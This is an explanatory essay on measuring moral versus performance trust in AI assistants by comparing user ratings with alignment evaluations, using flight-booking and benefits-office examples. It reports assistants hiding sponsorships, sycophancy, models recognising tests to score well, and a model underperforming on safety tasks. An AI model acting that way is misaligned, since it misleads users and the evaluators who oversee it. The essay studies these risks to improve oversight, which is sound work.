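Schlicker and colleagues present the model as theory and do not test it in the paper. A test for moral trust could borrow the design Jones and colleagues used for correct answers. After each conversation with a flight-booking assistant, half the customers would learn whether it had passed over a better flight to promote a sponsor, and the other half would not. If moral trust can be calibrated as performance trust can, the informed customers' moral ratings should come to reflect how often the assistant put the sponsor first.

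## Comparing moral trust with the results of alignment evaluations

Users' performance trust can be compared with an assistant's accuracy. Their moral trust needs to be compared with a record of how honestly and loyally the assistant behaves, measured independently of users' opinions. The best candidate is an alignment evaluation, which tests whether an AI system pursues its intended goals and follows its intended principles.

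### When an assistant deserves moral trust

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, all of them at Google, ask when a user's trust in an assistant is justified. They argue that it depends on competence and alignment. By alignment they mean both integrity and benevolence in the sense used by Mayer and colleagues, so their two conditions correspond closely to performance trust and moral trust. They apply both conditions to the developer as well as the assistant:

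| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can do what it is supposed to do | Fits the user's values and interests |
| Developer | Has the skill to build a capable assistant | Has the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one |

A well-meaning company can still fail the alignment condition if it doesn't know how to make a model behave as intended. For example, a company might train a medical assistant on a forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms, and the assistant might then give advice that no doctor would endorse.

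Other failures are deliberate. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who sees the assistant that books their holidays as a trusted friend, although its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay. Two years later, Wu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did much the same when a company's instructions suggested it.

An assistant that promotes sponsored flights as instructed would pass a test of whether it does what its company wants but fail a test of whether it serves the customer. Only the second result is evidence of how much moral trust the customer should have in the assistant.

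The condition on developers may be too strict. A company that cares only about profit might still build a loyal assistant, because disloyalty would drive customers away. Manzini and colleagues accept that developers often have commercial reasons to satisfy their users. The company's motives would then matter mostly as evidence of how long the assistant will stay loyal. Customers could reasonably trust the current version while worrying that the next one will be less loyal.

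"Justified" can also mean two things. Trust may be reasonable given the user's evidence, or it may be placed in an assistant that really is trustworthy. A customer who has seen only good recommendations and has no way of learning about the commissions is justified in the first sense but not the second. Manzini and colleagues mainly discuss the first, so they want users to have better evidence, from three levels:

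- **Design:** developers test the assistant before and after release, including how people interact with it and what effect it has on them.
- **Organisational practice:** developers publish claims that are precise enough for someone to prove them false, and set up internal teams to check them.
- **Third-party governance:** regulators, auditors and standards bodies check the developers and hold them to account.

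Manzini and colleagues think users need all three, because tests before release can't anticipate everything people will do with an assistant, and companies have goals that compete with their users' interests. Even with all three, they treat the evidence as a signal of trustworthiness, not proof. They leave open how much evaluation is enough, and whose values an assistant should follow when a user's own values are harmful.

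### Matching tests to moral ratings

Researchers could turn this account into a measurement by setting test results beside users' ratings. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Choose behaviours that correspond to the moral subscales of a questionnaire such as the MDMT, before seeing any results.
2. Test several assistants on those behaviours, using the same model versions and company instructions that customers get.
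3. Ask people who use each assistant to rate it on the matching subscales.
4. Compare the test results with the ratings, one behaviour at a time.

For flight-booking assistants, the match might look like this:

| MDMT subscale | Behaviour | Possible test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Honesty | How often it discloses that a recommendation is sponsored | Whether it would be candid about other things |
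| Ethical | Keeping to rules | How often it respects a customer's limits on sharing personal data | Whether the rules themselves are fair |
| Benevolent | Serving the user's interest | How often it recommends the best flight when a worse one pays commission | Whether it cares about the customer at all |

The honesty test has to cover omissions, such as the undisclosed sponsorships that Wu and colleagues found. In a preprint on political chatbots, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), conversations with chatbots that agreed with people made their views more extreme. This was mainly because the chatbots presented facts from only one side, which a chatbot can do by leaving facts out, without saying anything untrue.

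Researchers also need to check what a published test counts as a fault. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes SycEval, which tests whether models change their answers about mathematics and medicine when a user objects. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, but this figure includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected itself. Correcting a mistake is not a moral failing, so only giving in to a wrong objection should count against a model.

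Even switching to a user's wrong answer can result from a lack of skill. Models were most likely to switch when the user backed up the wrong answer with a citation. A model that recognises a bogus citation and agrees anyway is flattering the user, while one that believes the citation has made a mistake. To tell the two apart, researchers could first ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the citation supports the claim.

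### Comparing percentages with ratings

As with accuracy, no particular rating corresponds to a test result of 80%, so researchers would ask only whether assistants that behave better also get higher ratings. Suppose they get these invented results for four assistants:

| Assistant | Discloses sponsorship | Transparent rating | Recommends the best flight | Benevolent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
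| A | 95% | 5.1 | 50% | 5.4 |
| B | 80% | 4.9 | 90% | 4.6 |
| C | 45% | 4.2 | 85% | 4.4 |
| D | 30% | 4.0 | 40% | 5.6 |

In all six pairs of the four assistants, the one that discloses more sponsorships has the higher Transparent rating. For benevolence, the better-behaved assistant has the higher rating in only one pair, B and C. Users seem to judge these assistants' transparency well but their benevolence poorly, perhaps because A and D are friendlier.

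Averaging the two tests and the two ratings would hide this. The assistants rank B, A, C, D by average test result and A, D, B, C by average rating. These orders agree on three of the six pairs, the number expected from random ratings, even though the Transparent ratings put the assistants in exactly the right order.

The comparison needs many assistants as well as many users. With only four assistants, random ratings would rank them in the same order as the alignment evaluations one time in 24. Adding ten thousand users would make each average rating more precise, but there would still be only four assistants to rank.

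Ranking the assistants also can't show whether people trust all of them too much, because the ranking would be the same if every rating in the table were a point higher. Researchers could instead ask some users to predict the test result, for example by estimating how many of 100 sponsored recommendations the assistant would disclose. They could then compare a guess of 90 directly with a result of 45. This measures a belief about one kind of conduct, which is narrower than moral trust but much easier to check.

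Any such match leaves out some of what moral trust involves. All failures count equally in a percentage, though one lie about a drug's side effects may matter more than 50 undisclosed commissions. Tests also record conduct, while words such as "goodwill" are partly about motives.

The standard may differ between users, since integrity depends on which principles the trusting person accepts. A customer who wants the cheapest ticket and one who wants the lowest emissions would disagree about which flight is best, so the same assistant could deserve a different rating from each. The test should therefore use each customer's stated preferences.

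### Why ratings cannot replace the tests

If people could reliably sense dishonesty, researchers could skip the tests and just ask users. Studies of sycophancy suggest that they can't.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports both a test of models' behaviour and ratings of moral trust, but does not compare them. In the test, the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 online forum posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. When people described harmful acts such as forging a signature, the models approved in 47% of cases.

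The 47% covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. In the preprint version, the median model gave such a reply to about 1,430 of roughly 6,560 statements. For the forum posts, the researchers allowed the models only a one-word verdict, which isn't how people usually get advice from a chatbot. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the results may not describe today's models.

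In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. As in the live chats, the flattering replies, which took their side, earned more of both kinds of trust. On a scale from 0 to 7, they raised performance trust by 0.47 points in one experiment and 0.68 in the other, and moral trust by 0.61 and 0.68, respectively.

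These two experiments are better evidence of misplaced moral trust than the live chats, in which people discussed their own conflicts. The critical version in those chats was as unfair as the flattering one, because the researchers had told it to condemn the user's actions whatever they were. The gap in moral trust could partly reflect anger at an unfair critic, and the study had no neutral version for comparison.

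One of the experiments also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply, while keeping the text the same. Believing that a person wrote it raised moral trust by 1.09 points and performance trust by 0.56. This belief had a larger estimated effect on moral trust than the flattery did. A rating that depends so heavily on the supposed author is a poor measure of what the reply said, even though people may have good reasons to expect more goodwill from a person than from an AI.

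People can also mistake flattery for fairness. Participants in the live chats described the flattering version as objective about as often as the critical one. Rathje and colleagues found a stronger effect in politics, where people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Everett and colleagues cite the same preprint as evidence that people see sycophantic tools as more intelligent and more moral.

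In the first of the preprint's three experiments, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o about gun control or, in a comparison group, about cats and dogs. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that the researchers instructed one version to validate people's views and another to question them. Both versions were following instructions, so the difference in perceived bias came largely from whether the chatbot validated or questioned the participant's views.

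A developer who used moral trust ratings to choose between two models could therefore pick the one that more often tells people they did nothing wrong. The ratings measure what people believe about a model, and checking whether those beliefs are correct requires testing the model itself.

### When a model can't and when it won't

Expert assessors have to separate ability from morals too. An AI system may be safe because it can't do serious damage, or because it would behave well even if it could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues these points separately. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general.

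The evaluation organisation METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the company's safeguards or alignment training had worked.

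The reviewers' main reason for rating the risk low gives no grounds for more moral trust, but anyone who heard only "low risk" might conclude that the models were well-meaning. Greater skill normally gives people a reason for more performance trust, but enough of it would also remove the reviewers' main reason for thinking the models safe. A single score for "trust in the model" could not represent both effects.

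The same ambiguity arises when a model does badly at a task. In November 2026, OpenAI linked weaker work by one of its models on some safety tasks to the model's ethical doubts. An assessor who looked only at the quality of the work could mistake reluctance for a lack of skill. The moral judgment is also complicated, because a model with real objections to a task could honestly refuse it, but quietly doing a worse job would be dishonest.

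Both cases also show how much outsiders depend on what developers let them see. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR had more access for a different assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Third-party assessments like this reduce readers' need to trust the developer but require them to trust the assessor.

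### When the tests themselves are weak

Even so, a sceptic could reject alignment evaluations as a standard because they may be no more reliable than the ratings. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and that some may misbehave only in particular situations that testers have not found. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

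Volkswagen's diesel cars had the first problem. They passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions until it ended. Manzini and colleagues mention the scandal as an example of a company betraying its customers' trust.

A simple calculation shows how much test recognition could distort a result. Suppose an assistant recognises a share a of its tests and always discloses sponsorship in those. In the rest, it discloses at its ordinary rate, u. Its test score, t, is then

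t = a + (1 − a)u, so u = (t − a) / (1 − a).

If the assistant scores 90%, its ordinary rate depends heavily on how many tests it recognises:

| Tests recognised | Ordinary disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

A high score is therefore compatible with almost any conduct towards real customers, unless researchers know how often the assistant recognises a test. A low score is more informative. If the assistant discloses sponsorship in only 30% of tests, and recognising a test only makes it behave better, it can't disclose sponsorship more than 30% of the time in ordinary use. So even weak tests can show that people have too much moral trust in a system, though they are much less able to show that people have too little.

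This assumes the failures are real. Models sometimes fail because a scenario is confusing or looks like a game, and an assistant that "lies" in an obvious role-play has not deceived anyone. Testers should check that a failure recurs in realistic conditions before counting it against the model.

Test recognition can also distort comparisons between versions. If newer models recognise more often that they are being tested, their scores will rise even if their ordinary conduct stays the same. Users' moral ratings may rise too, because people tend to think a more capable AI is more moral. Both measures would then wrongly indicate that the newer models behave better.

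One remedy is to score the conversations that users rated. With the users' permission, researchers could compare the recommendation in each booking with the other flights on sale and record whether the assistant disclosed any commission. The assistant would be unlikely to treat a real booking as a test, and the score would describe the same conduct that the users had experienced. However, the travel company would have to reveal its commissions, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

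Researchers who need an exact standard can also build their own assistant and program it to conceal a fixed share of its sponsorships. They would then know how it behaves without relying on an alignment evaluation. However, people might spot a fault programmed for an experiment more easily than the faults of a commercial model, so even if their moral trust in the experimental assistant were well calibrated, this would not show that their trust in a commercial one is too.

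## Using the two scores in oversight and deployment decisions

Performance and moral trust ratings from users and supervisors can help an organisation decide which tasks to give an AI system, who should check its work and what they should look for. How much each rating matters depends on the system.

### Which kind of trust matters for which system

In a preprint on 20 AI systems, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett (2026) report that performance and moral ratings were both positively related to overall trust. The relative weight of the two ratings varied by system, with performance mattering more for Google Maps and morality more for killer drones.

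These weights show what people consider when they decide whether to trust a system, which isn't always what they should check. A quality can also have a low weight because people agree about it. If nearly everyone thinks a maps application is harmless, their moral ratings barely vary, so those ratings can't explain why some people trust it more than others. The application could still sell its users' location data or send drivers past shops that pay for the detour.

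*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) uses the example of an AI that selects military targets to argue for judging performance trust and moral trust separately. One system may be very good at finding targets, but we may learn nothing from that about its moral characteristics. Another may be less effective only because its designers built in safeguards to respect the laws of war. The paper argues that nobody should rank the two systems' trustworthiness on a single scale.

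People also seem to judge an AI by the job it does. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, who feared AI more when the abilities they expected it to have poorly matched those the job requires. An employer could therefore start with the qualities it would want in a person doing the same job. A court's research assistant needs to be impartial as well as knowledgeable, while a transcriber mostly needs to be accurate.

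### What large surveys have found

The largest survey to report something like the two kinds of trust separately is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, 65% had faith in AI's ability to provide accurate and reliable output, and 52% in its safety and ethical soundness. In Finland, half thought AI systems provide a helpful service, but only a third thought they are safe and secure to use. In Egypt, the figures were 83% and 72%. Trust in ability was higher in every country, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.

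The 52% figure is only a rough measure of moral trust, because it combines fairness and privacy with safety and security. Someone might think AI is unsafe because it makes dangerous mistakes, which is a doubt about performance.

The survey's figures for change over time lack even this rough separation. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. People may have noticed more errors or begun to doubt that AI treats them fairly.

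An older survey came closer to measuring moral trust. In *More Capable, Less Benevolent*, Novozhilova, Mays and colleagues (2024) asked 1,506 people about AI in education, healthcare and the creative arts. Respondents saw AI as more capable than benevolent across these settings. People have used AI much more since then, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Ratings like these don't translate directly into what people are willing to do. Among Gillespie and colleagues' respondents, 57% were willing to share information with healthcare AI, but only 48% were willing to rely on its output. This is the opposite of what one might expect from their ratings, which were higher for AI's ability than for its safety and ethics. The researchers attribute the difference to patients being used to sharing information with doctors, though they found the same difference in other applications.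 A hospital should therefore ask patients about both sharing information and relying on output, instead of inferring their willingness from trust scores.

### Four combinations of trust among supervisors

Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office supervise an AI assistant that calculates payments and drafts decision letters. Each caseworker may have high or low performance trust in the assistant, and high or low moral trust. Any of these ratings could be correct. The table lists the errors to expect when they are wrong. These errors are inferred from experiments on trust and advice, not from tested practice.

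| Performance trust | Moral trust | Likely error | What to check | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Approving drafts unread | Whether caseworkers catch planted faults | Error rates and examples of unfair drafts |
| High | Low | Accepting wrong sums but overruling fair decisions | Whether the overruled decisions were unfair | Error rates for sums; an independent fairness review |
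| Low | High | Redoing correct sums but missing unfair omissions | Whether the errors mostly favour one side | Accuracy figures; a count of who gains from errors |
| Low | Low | Ignoring sound drafts, or approving them unread to save time | What caseworkers do with each draft | Accuracy figures and a fairness review, reported separately |

Accuracy figures can correct a mistaken performance rating, much as learning the right answers helped the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

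The same figures do little to resolve a moral doubt. If a caseworker suspects that the assistant is biased against claimants, knowing that 94% of its decisions are correct doesn't help, because the other 6% might all go against claimants. Everett and colleagues warn developers that better performance alone might not increase moral trust. Myers and Everett found that people expect a more intelligent AI to have better motives, so better performance might also increase moral trust without good reason.

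If the caseworker's suspicion is right, the office should change the assistant or stop using it for the task. Reassuring the caseworker would only remove a useful check.

For caseworkers with high performance trust and high moral trust in the assistant, managers could plant two kinds of fault in practice drafts. Some drafts would contain a wrong sum, and others would have the right sum but leave out a benefit the claimant could also receive. Caseworkers who catch the wrong sums but miss the omissions would probably benefit more from training in spotting missing benefits than in arithmetic.

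Caseworkers who think the assistant is well-meaning but clumsy may blame every error on clumsiness. A simple check is to count who gains from the errors. Suppose auditors find 20 wrong decisions, 16 of which cost the claimant money. If errors were equally likely to help or hurt claimants, at least 16 of the 20 would hurt them only about 0.6% of the time. Caseworkers would then know to look for errors that cost claimants money, though the pattern doesn't prove that anyone intended the bias, since missing documents might usually lead to a lower payment.

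Features that make a system more moral can also lower its performance rating. Safeguards make the targeting system less effective, and an assistant that asks for missing documents before drafting a refusal will seem slower than one that refuses at once.

Managers may not notice when caseworkers have little trust of either kind, because staff under time pressure can approve drafts they don't believe in. Everett and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat AI use as evidence of public trust. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, trust and use correlated at .48, so differences in trust accounted for only about 23% of the variation in use.

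### A survey plan for the benefits office

The following plan for the benefits office is a proposal, and its results are invented. The office would survey caseworkers, who see hundreds of drafts; claimants, who know their own circumstances; and appeals staff, who see the decisions that people dispute. Caseworkers should answer anonymously, since they may not want to criticise a system their employer has bought.

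The office would run the first survey after a trial on old cases, before the assistant handles live ones. It would repeat the survey with the same caseworkers six weeks after launch and after every change to the model or its instructions.

Bertram Malle's 2025 slides for the Origen workshop show the words in version 2 of the MDMT, from which the office could choose eight:

- **Performance:** reliable, consistent, competent, meticulous
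- **Moral:** principled, has integrity, candid, considerate

Respondents would keep the "Does Not Fit" option. They would also answer two questions that the office can check against its records:

- "Of 100 payments the assistant calculates, how many are correct?"
- "Of 100 claimants who qualify for a benefit they didn't apply for, how many does the assistant tell?"

Auditors would work out the true figures from a random sample of cases. Suppose the office gets these results, and the supplier's update also makes the letters shorter:

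| | Before launch | After six weeks | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' performance score (0 to 7) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Caseworkers' moral score (0 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Claimants' moral score (0 to 7) | No claimants yet | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Payments correct, from the audit | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Claimants told about other benefits, from the audit | 84% | 85% | 50% |

The update made the sums more accurate, and the caseworkers' moral score rose along with their performance score. But the shorter letters often left out other benefits. Claimants rarely notice when a letter omits a benefit they haven't been told about, so their ratings didn't fall.

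If the office had used the assistant whenever caseworkers rated it at least 5 on both scores, the office would have rejected the assistant when it told 84% of eligible claimants about other benefits and accepted it when it told only 50%. The rule would also be too sensitive to chance. With 40 caseworkers whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, so a score of 4.9 is hardly different from 5.1.

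Claimants' scores also depend on the outcomes of their claims, because people judge an AI's decisions as fairer when they benefit from them. Suppose successful claimants give a moral rating of 6 and unsuccessful ones a 3. If the approval rate rises from 50% to 70%, the average rises from 4.5 to 5.1, even if the assistant is no more honest. The office should report the two groups' scores separately.

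Staff can also have their own interests. Everett and colleagues cite a die-rolling experiment in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. A manager with a savings target might likewise be content not to know why an AI assistant refuses so many claims.

The survey is still worth running because users may notice problems that the auditors didn't think to test for. If caseworkers' performance-trust score stays at 5.3 but their moral-trust score falls from 5.0 to 3.9, the office should ask them what they have seen and review recent decisions for unfairness. A fall in performance trust alone would be a reason to check the calculations. If moral trust falls among claimants but not among caseworkers, the office should look at what only claimants see, such as the final letters.

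Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that organisations use their eight-statement scale to monitor users' trust in language models over time. If the office averaged its two scores, this warning would appear only as a smaller drop, from 5.15 to 4.6, although a single score would be simpler to track.

A worrying survey result is a good reason to investigate the assistant, or to pause it if the possible harm is serious, but a reassuring result justifies keeping it in use only if the audit results also support doing so.

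### Over-reliance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

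Experiments support the concern. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated flight task in which people who received automated recommendations took more wrong actions and missed more necessary ones than people who worked without recommendations.

The human oversight rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them for standalone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Standalone systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the benefits office would have to comply by then. For high-risk AI built into products, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. This later date covers medical devices, including those used in hospitals. Organisations that provide or use AI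 must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

Article 14 doesn't require trust surveys or distinguish relying too much on a system's skill from relying too much on its fairness. An office could respond to it by teaching caseworkers how often the assistant gets sums wrong. They might then check every payment carefully but never consider what the letter leaves out. Separate scores, along with the planted faults, could show whether the training covered both risks.

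Knowing about a risk may not be enough to avoid it. In the *Warning labels* experiment, a banner about sycophancy lowered trust ratings without clearly reducing the chatbot's influence. The office should therefore check whether training changes which faults caseworkers catch, not only how they rate the assistant.

### Raising trust instead of earning it

Some critics worry that the study of trust helps companies manufacture it. Everett and colleagues describe how corporations and governments can use the language of "trustworthy AI" to look responsible while avoiding real commitments. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the European Commission's guidelines "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Developers could also misuse certification labels, as some companies use green labels to overstate their products' environmental benefits.

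Research can unintentionally encourage companies to seek trust they haven't earned. Everett and colleagues point out that a finding about what increases trust is easy to read as advice on how to increase it. Gillespie and colleagues, for example, say that trust is important because it underpins acceptance and sustained adoption, which could equally be a company's reason for seeking unearned trust.

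Separate scores could make the problem worse. If a company learns that only its moral trust score is low, it knows which impression to improve, and making its assistant more flattering may cost less than making it honest.

One possible safeguard is to set a target for the gap between what people expect and what auditors find. Raising trust narrows this gap only when people expect too little. Suppose that after the update, claimants expect the assistant to tell 80 of every 100 eligible people about other benefits, but it tells 50, a gap of 30. If friendlier letters raise the expectation to 90, the gap grows to 40. If the office instead fixes the letters so that the assistant tells 85 people, and expectations stay at 80, the gap shrinks to 5.

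This safeguard is untested and has a loophole. The office could warn claimants that the assistant tells only half of them about money they are owed, which would close the gap without getting anyone that money. The safeguard therefore also needs a minimum standard for how the assistant treats people, and auditors who don't answer to the office or its supplier.

Even well-calibrated trust doesn't settle whether the office should use the assistant. Everett and colleagues argue that if an AI could teach and grade as well as human teachers, it still wouldn't follow that schools should replace them with it. Claimants might likewise think the assistant is accurate and fair, and still want a person to make the decision that determines whether they can pay their rent.
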